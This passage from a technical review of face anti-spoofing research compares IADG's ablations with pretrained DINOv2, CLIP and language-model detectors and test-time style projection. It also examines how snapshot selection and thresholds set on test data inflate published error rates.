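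Zhou and colleagues attribute their lead mainly to working on individual images instead of aligning datasets. The comparison with AMEL cannot establish this, because IADG differs from it in many other ways. A direct test would be to add dataset labels to IADG, for example by letting CSA borrow styles only from other datasets, and see whether results get worse.

### What each component adds on O

All the ablations use C, I and M for training and O as the unseen dataset. In the main one, Zhou and colleagues start from the plain network with instance normalization and add one component at a time.

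| Version | HTER (%) | AUC (%) | Change in HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network with instance normalization | 19.75 | 87.46 | |
| + Dynamic Kernel Generator | 16.94 | 90.14 | −2.81 |
| + Categorical Style Assembly | 12.50 | 93.62 | −4.44 |
| + Asymmetric whitening | 8.86 | 97.14 | −3.64 |

How much each component helps depends on the order in which they are added. The filter generator lowered the HTER by 2.8 points when added first, but replacing it with fixed filters in the finished system raised the HTER by 4.5 points, to 13.33%. Using only computed filters gave 12.18%. (The table for this comparison lists the full system at 8.6% instead of 8.86%, with the same AUC, so the 8.6% is probably a misprint.) Combining fixed and computed filters was better than using either alone, but there are no results for splits other than half and half.

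A second set of tests changes only the whitening loss. The row without whitening comes from the previous table.

| Whitening loss | HTER (%) | AUC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.50 | 93.62 |
| All pairs | 14.89 | 91.51 |
| All pairs, GDWCT's version | 14.13 | 92.68 |
| Selective, as in *RobustNet* | 11.97 | 94.25 |
| Fixed share, equal for both classes | 10.69 | 95.70 |
| Fixed share, smaller for spoofs | 8.86 | 97.14 |

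Whitening every pair scored 2.4 points worse than no whitening. On street scenes, full whitening scored about the same as normalization alone, so the harm appears greater for faces. This fits the argument that correlations between channels carry evidence of a spoof.

The selective loss from *RobustNet* was only half a point better than no whitening. Switching to a fixed, equal share gained another 1.3 points, but the result does not show why, because the two versions differ in at least two ways. The fixed share limits the number of suppressed pairs, and the new loss also covers the restyled features.

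### Testing the asymmetry

Zhou and colleagues tried five ratios between the shares for live faces and spoofs. The last column gives the approximate number of pairs suppressed in spoofs for a layer with 128 channels, assuming the share for live faces stays at 0.3%.

| Live : spoof | HTER (%) | AUC (%) | Pairs suppressed in spoofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 10.69 | 95.70 | 24 |
| 1 : 0.8 | 10.24 | 96.10 | 20 |
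| 1 : 0.5 | 10.20 | 96.37 | 12 |
| 1 : 0.2 | 8.86 | 97.14 | 5 |
| 1 : 0.1 | 9.86 | 96.62 | 2 |

All four unequal ratios did better than the equal one, and AUC rose steadily as the ratio fell to 1 : 0.2. This trend is more convincing than a single comparison, and it supports suppressing fewer pairs in spoofs. It doesn't necessarily support treating the classes differently, because every unequal ratio also lowers the total number of suppressed pairs. Using a share of 0.18% for both classes would have controlled for this by matching the total in the best version. Reversing the ratio, giving spoofs the larger share, would have tested the stated reason directly.

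They also conclude that a small constraint on spoofs helps, because 1 : 0.2 did better than 1 : 0.1, but the table has no row in which spoofs are exempt. There are also no results for other shares for live faces, so it is unclear whether 0.3% is a good choice or how much the choice matters.

The pictures offer weaker support. Zhou and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the image regions that most influenced a network's decision. The highlighted regions shifted between scenes without AIAW and stayed mostly on the face with it. But a few pictures cannot establish a general pattern, and a network that relies on the face region may still be responding to the camera's blur there. In a t-SNE plot, live faces are also closer together than under a method that aligns datasets. The asymmetric loss should have this effect, but the two methods differ in more than their whitening.

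### Noise and tuning on a single dataset

Each ablation result is a single figure with no spread over repeated runs. *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* gives a rough idea of the random variation. Over three training runs of its own method for each test, the HTER had a spread of 0.28 points on O, 0.83 on I and 0.43 on C. The spread on M was zero, perhaps because the dataset is so small that few different scores are possible. If IADG varies by a similar amount on O, chance cannot explain the main steps of 2.8 to 4.4 points. The one-point difference between the ratios 1 : 0.2 and 1 : 0.1 is less certain, because three runs of a different method on a different network are only a rough guide.

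Zhou and colleagues also tuned the ratio on O, comparing five settings and making the best one part of the method. The 8.86% on O therefore partly reflects choosing the luckiest or best-suited setting for that dataset. A developer without images from O might have chosen 1 : 0.5 and had an HTER of 10.20%. The results on I, M and C are less affected, because Zhou and colleagues used the same ratio there and report no comparison of ratios on those datasets. The paper also does not explain how they chose the snapshot for each test. Choosing it on the target data, as some papers in this field do, would lower all four error rates.

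The advantage of using O for the ablations is that it has far more videos than the other datasets, so a few unusual faces have little effect. But O contains only prints and replays. The argument for asymmetry is that spoofs vary, so the cut and warped photos in C would test it better.

### The released code and other teams' results

Zhou and colleagues released their code, trained models, and training and inference logs in October 2023. Anyone with the datasets can therefore run the models and check the scores, but this would not show whether retraining from new random weights gives similar results.

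No other team seems to have published a retraining of the full method on O, C, I and M. Later papers, including Yang and colleagues' and *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, often repeat the original figures, which adds no evidence. *Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* reran IADG, but without the Dynamic Kernel Generator, so that all the methods would have the same network. It acknowledges some of the same research grants as the IADG paper, so it may well come from the same group. The table gives the HTER in per cent.

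| Training data | Unseen dataset | Full IADG, as published | Later run without the generator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other three | O | 8.86 | 11.45 | +2.59 |
| Other three | I | 10.62 | 11.04 | +0.42 |
| Other three | M | 5.41 | 8.45 | +3.04 |
| Other three | C | 8.70 | 12.74 | +4.04 |
| M and I | C | 24.07 | 23.51 | −0.56 |
| M and I | O | 18.47 | 22.70 | +4.23 |

These runs extend the evidence beyond O. The reduced version, which lacks the generator, did worse in five of the six tests, so the generator probably helps, although other differences between the two sets of runs may contribute. Style diversification and whitening alone did not consistently beat AMEL, the best earlier method. Their average error over the four standard tests was 10.9%, two points lower than AMEL's, but nearly all of that lead came from I, and AMEL did slightly better on O and C.

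The result on O also shows how much such figures can vary. The original paper reported 13.33% with fixed filters in place of the generator, and the later one reported 11.45% for what appears to be nearly the same system. This 1.9-point difference is about as large as the benefit of asymmetric over equal whitening. Runs within one paper share their code and settings and should vary less than this, but testing the benefit of asymmetry still requires repeated runs on more than one dataset.

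*Suppress and Rebalance* (2024) reimplements IADG and tests it on colour, depth and infrared images from four other datasets. IADG was designed for colour images, so an added layer first merged the three image types into three channels. Its average HTER was 30.3%, compared with 29.2% for SSAN, 34.2% for SSDG and 35.2% for a plain vision transformer. Among four methods designed for colour images, IADG was best on one dataset and worst on another.

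The ranking also changed with the network. On a transformer with small added modules for combining the three kinds of image, IADG had an HTER of 24.2%, ahead of SSDG at 26.1% and SSAN at 26.9%. The merging layer may have worked poorly with IADG. Its HTER was 40.7% when depth was missing at test time and 42.2% when infrared was missing, but 37.5% when both were missing. This suggests that a mismatched combination of inputs raised the error more than the lack of information did, so the benchmark is weak evidence about how IADG performs with an ordinary camera.

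## Large pretrained models and adjustment at test time as alternatives

IADG trains a fairly small network to be less sensitive to style, using faces from only a few cameras. One alternative is to start from a large model pretrained on a huge and varied collection of images. Another is to adjust the features of each new image at test time to be closer to those of the training images.

### What pretraining may supply

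The two most common kinds of pretraining in recent detectors, DINOv2 and CLIP, need no spoof labels. DINOv2 uses two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher's output on different crops of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slow-moving average of the student's. CLIP turns pictures and their captions into vectors, and training makes the vectors of matching pairs similar. Both models were trained on more than a hundred million images.

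Pretraining on a large image collection could give robustness that a special loss cannot. In three face datasets, a colour cast may occur mostly with spoofs. In a collection of many millions of photos, the same cast occurs with people, dogs and furniture, so it predicts little about the subject. The pretrained network also starts with features for many textures and shapes, so it has less to learn from the small face datasets.

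Pretraining rarely depends on whether an image is a photo of another photo. The caption "a man in a blue shirt" fits a live face and a good print of it equally well, so CLIP can match both images to the caption without distinguishing them. DINOv2's training changes the colours of image crops and blurs some of them, which favours features that are insensitive to colour and blur. *Primitive-Driven Compositional Forensic Visual Prompting for Open-World Face Anti-Spoofing* similarly argues that matching images to text favours broad categories and may suppress fine detail. Its detector therefore discards CLIP's text encoder and uses learned visual prompts to find local evidence in the image patches.

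Ibrahim and colleagues tested how much the pretrained features contain by freezing the network and training only a linear classifier on top. The average HTER over the four standard tests was 22.6% for DINOv2 and 24.6% for its successor DINOv3, about the same as MADDG's 23.1%. They then allowed small changes to the network through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

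$$W' = W + BA$$

For a 768 by 768 matrix at rank 8, LoRA trains 12,288 parameters instead of 589,824. The HTER fell to 13.1% for DINOv2 and 10.9% for DINOv3. So pretraining gave the detector a good starting point, but it still had to learn from real and spoofed faces which features mattered.

### Fifteen pretrained networks

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* compared 15 pretrained networks on the four standard tests, using only ordinary augmentation such as flips, rotation and brightness changes. The table gives AUC in per cent. "Views" means DINO's comparison of crops, and "masking" means predicting hidden parts of an image.

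| Network | Pretraining | Unseen M | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with registers | Views | 97.47 | 98.30 | 93.83 | 95.38 | 96.25 |
| DINOv2 | Views | 96.90 | 98.02 | 91.05 | 96.23 | 95.55 |
| Swin Transformer | Labels | 97.20 | 98.78 | 92.44 | 93.42 | 95.46 |
| CLIP | Captions | 98.52 | 94.95 | 92.20 | 95.95 | 95.41 |
| DINOv3 | Views | 95.42 | 98.80 | 89.21 | 97.13 | 95.14 |
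| DINO | Views | 97.01 | 97.00 | 91.12 | 94.80 | 94.98 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 91.81 | 96.82 | 95.30 | 91.96 | 93.97 |
| MobileViT | Labels | 96.73 | 94.99 | 82.92 | 90.80 | 91.36 |
| BEiT | Masking | 97.25 | 95.80 | 82.24 | 88.89 | 91.05 |
| ConvNeXt | Labels | 95.95 | 95.78 | 84.87 | 84.26 | 90.22 |
| MAE | Masking | 94.41 | 90.00 | 84.06 | 91.84 | 90.08 |
| Data2vec | Masking | 88.82 | 95.13 | 77.36 | 93.47 | 88.70 |
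| EfficientFormer | Labels | 93.67 | 93.55 | 81.61 | 84.55 | 88.35 |
| DeiT-base | Labels | 88.82 | 83.21 | 77.36 | 75.17 | 81.14 |
| DeiT-tiny | Labels | 90.10 | 69.40 | 68.09 | 78.63 | 76.56 |

The best network was DINOv2 with registers, at 96.25%. Registers are extra slots in which a transformer can store information about the whole image. Without them, DINOv2 tends to store this information in the slots of unimportant background patches, which then attract too much attention. Registers raised the average by 0.7 points, but most of the gain was on I, and the result on O got worse.

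IADG, which combines whitening, new styles and computed filters, has a published average of 96.57%, only 0.3 points higher than that of a pretrained network with a plain classifier. The pretrained network did better than IADG on dataset C and worse on the other three.

The paper concludes that self-supervised models, which learn without labels, generally beat supervised ones. The table only partly supports this, because although the DINO models and CLIP did well, the supervised Swin came third, and ViT-B, also supervised, beat all three masking models. The networks also differ in architecture, size and amount of pretraining data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the type of pretraining. DeiT-base and Data2vec have identical figures on both M and I, which suggests a copying error in one of the rows.

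### The full DINOv2 detector and IADG

The paper then adds FAS-Aug, the patch-pasting augmentation, and a loss on individual patches to the best network, and trains all its layers. The HTERs below are percentages. The last two rows come from models trained only on M and I.

| Training data | Unseen dataset | DINOv2 detector | IADG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other three | M | 8.86 | 5.41 |
| Other three | C | 4.49 | 8.70 |
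| Other three | I | 9.81 | 10.62 |
| Other three | O | 7.35 | 8.86 |
| Other three | Average | 7.63 | 8.40 |
| M and I | C | 8.29 | 24.07 |
| M and I | O | 12.11 | 18.47 |

With three training datasets, the DINOv2 detector's lead is small and comes mostly from C. Its threshold was set using the test labels, which lowers its HTER. Three other detectors without a language model have lower average HTERs in the same comparison: DiVT-M at 7.08%, DiffFAS at 6.86% and the method from *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* at 6.52%.

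The results with two training datasets are better evidence for pretraining. Going from three datasets to two raised IADG's HTER by 15.4 points on C and 9.6 on O, but the DINOv2 detector's by only 3.8 and 4.8. These smaller increases are consistent with pretraining making up for a lack of variety in the face data. The next best method had an HTER of 15.06% on C, and another had 15.10% on O. The choice of threshold probably doesn't explain the DINOv2 detector's whole advantage, because its AUC on C was also much higher than IADG's (97.1% compared with 85.1%).

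However, the DINOv2 detector is a transformer with 87 million parameters and general pretraining, while IADG uses a much smaller convolutional network designed for this task. They also use different augmentation, losses and thresholds. A fairer test of IADG's ideas would train the DINOv2 detector with and without IADG's whitening loss.

### Detectors that use language

CLIP can classify a face image by comparing its vector with those of two sentences, such as "This is a real face" and "This is a spoof face", and choosing the closer sentence. FLIP fine-tunes CLIP in this way, with several hand-written sentences per class. The sentences are the same for every image, so FLIP can compute their vectors once and use only the image encoder afterwards. CFPL replaces the hand-written sentences with learned prompts, which two small transformers help produce.

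I-FAS treats face anti-spoofing as answering a question about a picture. CLIP's image encoder passes features to a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, which outputs "real" or "spoof" and a one-sentence explanation. Training adjusts only the 104 million parameters that connect the encoder to the language model, but the whole system has to run for every face. The table gives the HTER in per cent.

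| System | Parameters | Unseen M | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 detector | 87 million | 8.86 | 4.49 | 9.81 | 7.35 | 7.63 |
| FLIP | 170 million | 4.95 | 0.54 | 4.25 | 2.31 | 3.01 |
| CFPL | 157 million | 1.43 | 2.56 | 5.43 | 2.50 | 2.98 |
| I-FAS | 3.1 billion | 0.32 | 0.04 | 3.22 | 1.74 | 1.33 |

FLIP's result is not directly comparable with IADG's. *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) lists FLIP among the systems trained on CelebA-Spoof as well as the three usual datasets. Adding CelebA-Spoof lowered the average HTER of the paper's detector from 3.74% to 2.35%.

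They also fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with LoRA and an ordinary classifier, without any text, and got an average HTER of 3.97%. Much of the advantage of FLIP and CFPL may therefore come from CLIP's image encoder and how it was fine-tuned, rather than from language.

### A solved task or an exhausted benchmark?

I-FAS has an HTER of 0.32% on M. If the test scored whole videos, rejecting one live video would add more than twice that to the HTER. A better method has almost no room to show an improvement on M or C.

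A harder test in *From Intuition to Investigation* shows that the task is far from solved. Every system was trained only on CelebA-Spoof and then tested on eleven other datasets, several of which contain masks. The table gives the HTER in per cent. TAR-FAS is the paper's own system.

| System | Standard tests, average | Standard test on O | CelebA-Spoof to eleven, average | CelebA-Spoof to O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
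| FLIP | 3.01 | 2.31 | 18.73 | 20.57 |
| I-FAS | 1.33 | 1.74 | 11.30 | 14.86 |
| TAR-FAS | 1.30 | 1.91 | 7.54 | 14.45 |

New kinds of mask explain part of the increase. On HiFiMask, a dataset of realistic masks, I-FAS had an HTER of 28.2% and TAR-FAS 18.0%. But O contains only prints and replays, and errors on it were also more than seven times as high as in the standard test. CelebA-Spoof shows far more people than C, I and M together, so a shortage of faces does not explain the higher errors. TAR-FAS's AUC on O also fell from 99.7% to 92.6%, so the threshold cannot be the only problem.

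A likely explanation is that C, I and M resemble O in ways that CelebA-Spoof does not. All four are sets of short videos that researchers recorded with similar kinds of prints and screens. Yusuf and colleagues found a similar gap in the opposite direction. After training on O, C and M, their detector had an HTER of 10.7% on CelebA-Spoof, almost three times its average on the standard tests.

(FLIP's average of 18.73% does not match its eleven listed results, which average 23.8%. One of these is an HTER of 80.7% with an AUC of 73.6%. This is impossible, because an HTER that high would limit the AUC to about 39%, so the entry is probably a misprint.)

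The error rates may also be low because CLIP saw frames from the four datasets during pretraining. Neither *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* nor *From Intuition to Investigation* reports a search for such overlap. However, if seeing O in advance had greatly helped a system, that system should also have done well on O after training on CelebA-Spoof. None of these three systems did, which is indirect evidence that overlap is not the main reason for the low error rates.

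### Moving a new image towards known styles

Categorical Style Assembly prepares the classifier for new cameras by varying the styles in training, but it can't produce channel means above the highest stored value. *Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* introduces TTDG, which instead moves each new image into the range of known styles. This is an attempt to reduce $\gamma$, the distance between the unseen domain and the nearest mixture of source domains in the bound by Albuquerque and colleagues.

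TTDG learns 64 "style bases" during training. Each is a list of channel means $\mu_n$ and standard deviations $\sigma_n$. A new image with statistics $\mu$ and $\sigma$ goes through three steps:

1. The system measures the image's similarity to each basis as the sum of two cosines:

$$d_n = \cos(\mu,\mu_n)+\cos(\sigma,\sigma_n)$$

2. It turns the similarities into weights that add up to one:

$$w_n = \frac{e^{d_n}}{\sum_m e^{d_m}}$$

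3. It blends the bases with these weights, and AdaIN gives the image's features the blended means and deviations.

(The formula printed in the paper compares $\sigma$ with $\mu_n$ instead of $\sigma_n$, probably by mistake.)

Suppose there are only two bases, with means of 10 and 4 in one channel, and a new phone gives that channel a mean of 30. If the similarities are 1.9 and 1.0, the weights are 0.71 and 0.29, and the channel's new mean is 8.3, which is within the range the classifier was trained on.

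With 64 bases, the weights are more evenly spread. One training loss pushes the bases towards orthogonality, where the cosine between any two is zero. If they were exactly orthogonal and an image matched one perfectly, that basis would get a weight of $e^2/(e^2+63)$, or about 10%, and each of the others would get about 1.4%. The new style is therefore a mixture of many bases, even when one fits much better than the rest.

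A second loss keeps each restyled feature closer to its own original than to the original features of other images in the batch. Training also includes the projection, so the classifier learns from projected features. At test time the model's weights do not change, and the system can process one image at a time, while methods that update the model usually need batches of images from the new site.

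TTDG had an average HTER of 8.1% with the same type of convolutional network as IADG, compared with 10.9% for IADG without its filter generator. With a vision transformer, TTDG's average was 7.8%. When trained only on M and I, the convolutional version of TTDG had an HTER of 17.8% on C and 17.7% on O, much worse than the DINOv2 detector.

The choice of bases made a large difference. Random training styles gave an average of 13.9%, farthest point sampling 11.0% and the learned bases 8.1%. Three other ways of shifting styles at test time gave 12.4% to 13.5%. But the finished system was not tested with the projection switched off, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from adjusting the test image and how much from the changes to training.

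With 128 channels, comparing an image with 64 bases adds about 16,000 multiplications, far fewer than a typical convolutional layer uses.

The greater risk is that the projection removes evidence of a spoof. The same bases are used for live and spoofed faces, because the label of a new face is unknown. Suppose a channel that detects ripples has a mean of 2 for live faces and 6 for replays. If the projection moves both means to about 4, that difference disappears. As with instance normalization, the pattern within the channel remains, and training with the projection should teach the classifier to use it. But a new kind of attack might differ from live faces mainly in a channel's mean, which the projection could hide. The paper also describes two other dangers. Badly chosen bases could move an image in the wrong direction, and learned bases could distort its content, which the second loss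 is meant to prevent.

### Light adaptation of DINO and CLIP

Ibrahim and colleagues built DINOFAS around live faces because spoofs are too varied to form one compact group. SSDG aligns only live faces for much the same reason. DINOFAS learns a prototype, a single point representing live faces. It scales every feature vector to length 1 and scores a face by its distance from the prototype, which can range from 0 to 2. Training pulls live faces to within about 0.5 of the prototype and pushes spoofs beyond about 1.6.

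A separate branch learns to classify the type of attack, but training it does not change the shared network. Another loss makes the features of the two branches differ. DINOFAS had an average HTER of 9.1% on the standard tests, slightly worse than IADG's published result, and its HTER on I was 17.3%. A larger version of the same network did worse, averaging 11.4%.

The system did far better when only the camera changed, with an average error of 0.17% in a test within O that leaves out one phone at a time. A new phone seems to be a minor problem when the rooms and spoofs stay similar, which agrees with what Costa-Pazo and colleagues found.

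DINOFAS still diversifies style by mixing the styles of faces with the same label, but only during training. The plain LoRA classifier on DINOv3, which does no style mixing, came within two points of the full system.

Yusuf and colleagues train their detector, CP-JEPA, without a loss that suppresses style. They first train CLIP's image encoder with LoRA for 40 epochs to separate live faces from spoofs. For another 40 epochs, they hide 30% of the image patches from a student network, which must predict the features that a teacher network computes for those patches from the complete image. The student must also classify the incomplete face and give a similar answer for the complete one. Predicting the hidden patches is meant to teach the network how the parts of a face fit together. Only the image encoder and its classifier remain at test time.

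CP-JEPA had an average HTER of 3.74% on the standard tests, less than half of IADG's 8.40%. Most of this improvement comes from the plain CLIP detector, which reached 3.97% after the same total number of epochs. CP-JEPA's extra losses helped only on M, where the HTER fell from 4.17% to 2.50%, a difference of at most two or three live videos. They made no difference on C and slightly raised the error on I and O.

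Even the plain detector's result is hard to interpret. FoundPAD, an earlier system that also adapts CLIP with LoRA, averaged 10.6% with an encoder of the same size, including 21% on M. The two methods are nearly the same, yet their results differ by more than six points, which is larger than most of the gains that papers attribute to suppressing style. Part of this gap may be because Yusuf and colleagues used labelled images from the target dataset to choose their snapshots.

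Both systems were also tested on SiW-Mv2, a dataset with 14 kinds of attack, by leaving each kind out of training in turn. HTER averaged 4.3% for DINOFAS and 3.4% for CP-JEPA but varied widely between attacks. DINOFAS reached 19.6% on novelty glasses, and CP-JEPA reached 12.5% on make-up that hides a person's identity.

### Models that give reasons

TAR-FAS, the system in *From Intuition to Investigation*, starts from an eight-billion-parameter model that processes images and text. It gives a quick answer, then chooses image-analysis tools and uses their output to reach a final decision. The tools can enlarge part of the face, trace edges, describe texture with local binary patterns or split the image into frequencies. Training begins with labelled faces and 16,172 annotated images from CelebA-Spoof. The last stage rewards the model for correct answers and for using several kinds of tool.

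On the eleven unseen datasets, the final decisions had an HTER of 7.5%, compared with 10.5% for the quick answers. A version that could only enlarge the image had 10.6%. This suggests the other tools provide detail the pretrained model otherwise misses. Several of these tools are the hand-designed features that did badly across datasets when older detectors relied on them alone.

TAR-FAS uses tools that make texture and frequency patterns more visible. This literature treats such patterns as part of style, which TAR-FAS does not suppress. The approach relies on the model to determine whether a pattern comes from a spoof or from the camera.

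TAR-FAS's written explanations deserve some caution because another AI model wrote the example explanations after receiving the type of attack as a hint. TAR-FAS may therefore have learned to write plausible explanations for a known answer. However, the researchers had people check that the example explanations were logically consistent with the tool results.

Yu and Yu (2026), in *Grounding-Aware Judge Reward Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing*, address the problem of invented reasons. They first trained a seven-billion-parameter model on 14,286 CelebA-Spoof images paired with written explanations. It sometimes rejected live faces because of glare or print marks that were not there. They then added a stage in which a larger model scores each explanation, mainly on whether the evidence it mentions is visible in the image. This method also has no component that suppresses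 style.

The table gives the average of the two error rates in per cent. LCC-FASD is a dataset collected from many contributors.

| Model | CelebA-Spoof | LCC-FASD (unseen) | M (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 9.8 | 28.2 | 41.0 |
| Trained on written explanations | 3.3 | 28.8 | 43.1 |
| With rewards for correct answers and format | 3.3 | 27.0 | 42.9 |
| With the explanation score as well | 3.5 | 27.3 | 40.9 |

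Scoring the explanations helped on M but not on LCC-FASD. The system's error on M averaged 41.3% over three runs, with a spread of 1.2 points, so it did no better there than the much smaller CLIP model.

TAR-FAS was also trained on CelebA-Spoof, and its HTER on M was only 5.7%. The two systems differ in their training, face crops and image encoders, and Yu and Yu kept their encoder frozen. Their model gives a direct verdict, while TAR-FAS outputs a score that can be thresholded. Yu and Yu's result shows that a large pretrained model that explains its answers can be almost as unreliable as guessing on a new dataset, even one as old and small as M.

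## How published test scores are chosen and how far they fall under stricter rules

Anyone who trains a spoof detector has to decide when to stop training and where to set the threshold. Many papers use the test dataset's labels to make one or both decisions. The operator of a real system can't do this, because nobody has labelled the faces that will appear in front of a new camera. A detector's published error rate can therefore be much lower than its error rate in real use.

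### Reporting the best snapshot

Training produces snapshots of the model, usually one per epoch. According to Sun and colleagues, papers in this field usually report the snapshot with the lowest error on the unseen dataset, a convention they trace to SSDG. They plotted the HTER on M over 100 epochs for SSDG and SA-FAS and found that it fluctuated, especially early in training. The best snapshot usually comes from an early epoch, but the source datasets can't be used to identify which one.

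Choosing the lowest of many fluctuating error rates improves the reported result even if all the snapshots are equally good. Suppose a detector's measured HTER varies randomly around 15% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The lowest of 100 independent measurements would be about 10% on average. Measurements from successive epochs are not independent, so the effect is usually smaller, but it favours methods whose training is unstable.

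Sun and colleagues avoided this choice by averaging the scores from the last ten epochs. They ended training once the loss on the labels had stayed below 0.001 for ten epochs, or at a fixed maximum. Besides SA-FAS, they tested the ResNet-18 versions of SSDG and SSAN, and PatchNet, which learns to recognise different types of small image patch. The table gives the mean HTER in per cent ± the standard deviation over the ten epochs.

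| Method | Reported result | Unseen M | Unseen C | Unseen I | Unseen O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSDG | Best snapshot | 7.38 | 10.44 | 11.71 | 15.61 | 11.3 |
| SSDG | Last ten epochs | 14.65 ± 1.21 | 28.76 ± 0.89 | 22.84 ± 1.14 | 15.83 ± 1.29 | 20.5 |
| SSAN | Best snapshot | 6.67 | 10.00 | 8.88 | 13.72 | 9.8 |
| SSAN | Last ten epochs | 21.79 ± 3.68 | 26.44 ± 2.91 | 35.39 ± 8.04 | 25.72 ± 3.74 | 27.3 |
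| PatchNet | Best snapshot | 7.10 | 11.33 | 13.40 | 11.82 | 10.9 |
| PatchNet | Last ten epochs | 25.92 ± 1.13 | 36.26 ± 1.98 | 29.75 ± 2.76 | 23.49 ± 1.80 | 28.9 |
| SA-FAS | Best snapshot | 5.95 | 8.78 | 6.58 | 10.00 | 7.8 |
| SA-FAS | Last ten epochs | 14.36 ± 1.10 | 19.40 ± 0.66 | 11.48 ± 1.10 | 11.29 ± 0.32 | 14.1 |

All sixteen error rates rose, although SSDG's on O barely changed. SSAN's HTER on I quadrupled, and its results there varied widely even between neighbouring snapshots. Sun and colleagues suspect that its adversarial loss is the cause. The ranking also changed, with SSDG moving from the highest average error of the four methods at their best snapshots to the second lowest at the end of training.

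Under the same rule, plain ERM averaged 17.2% and SSDG, SSAN and PatchNet all did worse, so their published advantage over ordinary training disappeared. SA-FAS kept an advantage of about three points. But with its threshold set to misclassify 5% of one class, it classified only 64% of the other class correctly on average.

These numbers probably overstate the errors of the three older methods. Their designers may have tuned them for shorter training, and a developer could use held-out source data to stop training earlier. Sun and colleagues also had an interest in the outcome, since they designed the method that scored best.

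### An independent comparison

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), from the South Korean company Naver and several universities, ran some of the same methods in *Advancing Cross-Domain Generalizability in Face Anti-Spoofing*. They compared plain training with PatchNet and SA-FAS on three sizes of network. The table gives the average percentage HTER over the four standard tests.

| Training method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | ResNet-50 |
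|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 14.2 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| PatchNet | 16.4 | 14.9 | 15.5 |
| SA-FAS | 10.6 | 9.9 | 11.6 |

PatchNet did much better here than in the re-test by Sun and colleagues, but it was still worse than plain training at every size. SA-FAS beat plain training by 3.6, 3.0 and 1.1 points. It probably does help, because two teams found an advantage of about three points on ResNet-18 or a slightly larger network. But more than half of its lead came from the test on I, and on M the two methods had the same HTER with ResNet-18. The table has no spreads, so the smaller differences could be chance.

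Kim and colleagues also show that a model's scores can vary between frames of the same video. For five frames of one live video from C, a ResNet-18 gave probabilities of being live of 0.97, 0.33, 0.52, 0.17 and 0.98. With a threshold of 0.5, it would have accepted the person in three frames and rejected them in two. Yusuf and colleagues test only the middle frame of each video, while *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* samples five frames. Two papers can therefore report an HTER on the same dataset after testing different images.

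### What is known about IADG

Sun and colleagues did not re-test IADG. *Gradient Alignment for Cross-Domain Face Anti-Spoofing* came out later and adopted their stricter rule, but it lists IADG only among the best-snapshot results. Its own method, GAC-FAS, went from an average HTER of 6.5% to 12.5%, and from 4.29% to 12.51% on I. (It copies the results for the older methods from Sun and colleagues, with SSDG's figures for I and M swapped.)

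The same paper does plot how IADG's training loss changes when the weights change slightly. IADG ended in a sharp minimum, where small changes raise the loss steeply, and GAC-FAS in a flatter one. This is weak evidence that IADG's test scores would be less stable, because SA-FAS also ended in a sharp minimum and its scores varied less over the last ten epochs than those of GAC-FAS.

*Test-Time Domain Generalization for Face Anti-Spoofing* reran IADG without the filter generator, so that result cannot isolate the effect of choosing a snapshot either. No published re-test seems to give IADG's error at the end of training. For the five methods with both kinds of result, the average HTER rose by 6 to 18 points. A 6-point rise would take IADG from 8.4% to about 14%, level with SA-FAS. This is a rough guess, because the IADG paper does not explain how its snapshots were chosen.

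### Setting the threshold on the test set

A good snapshot can still fail if its threshold no longer suits its scores. Suppose live faces score 0.8 on average and spoofs 0.3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The operator sets the threshold halfway between, at 0.55, and then a new camera lowers every score by 0.2.

| Situation | Threshold | Live faces rejected | Spoofs accepted | HTER |
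|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old camera | 0.55 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| New camera, old threshold | 0.55 | 31% | Almost none | 15% |
| New camera, threshold reset with test labels | 0.35 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Camera that raises scores by 0.2, old threshold | 0.55 | Almost none | 31% | 15% |

The AUC is 99.98% in every row. A paper that resets the threshold on the test set would report an HTER of 0.6%, while the operator would turn away almost a third of honest users. A camera that raised the scores instead would produce the same HTER of 15%, but the system would let in almost a third of attacks, so the false acceptance and false rejection rates should be reported separately alongside their average.

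*When EER Hides Deployment Failure* (2026), an audit of detectors for faked speech, gives the general rule. If $g$ is a strictly increasing function, then

$$g(s(x)) \ge g(t) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad s(x) \ge t$$

so changing every score $s(x)$ to $g(s(x))$ leaves the possible pairs of error rates unchanged. The ROC curve and the equal error rate (EER) stay the same however badly the old threshold now fits. The rule also works in reverse. A correction that only rescales the scores cannot improve the EER, so its benefits will appear only in measures with a fixed threshold.

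*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Domain-Generalizable Face Anti-Spoofing* sets its threshold where the two error rates are equal on the test set, so the 7.63% it reports as HTER is an EER.

There is a reasonable case for reporting the EER, labeled as such. *Exploring Active Data Selection Strategies for Continuous Training in Deepfake Detection* (2025) acknowledges that the EER requires the test labels, but uses it deliberately because it measures how well a detector separates the classes regardless of where the threshold is. A developer needs to know whether the threshold or the separation has failed, since a misplaced threshold is much easier to fix than features that no longer separate live faces from spoofs.

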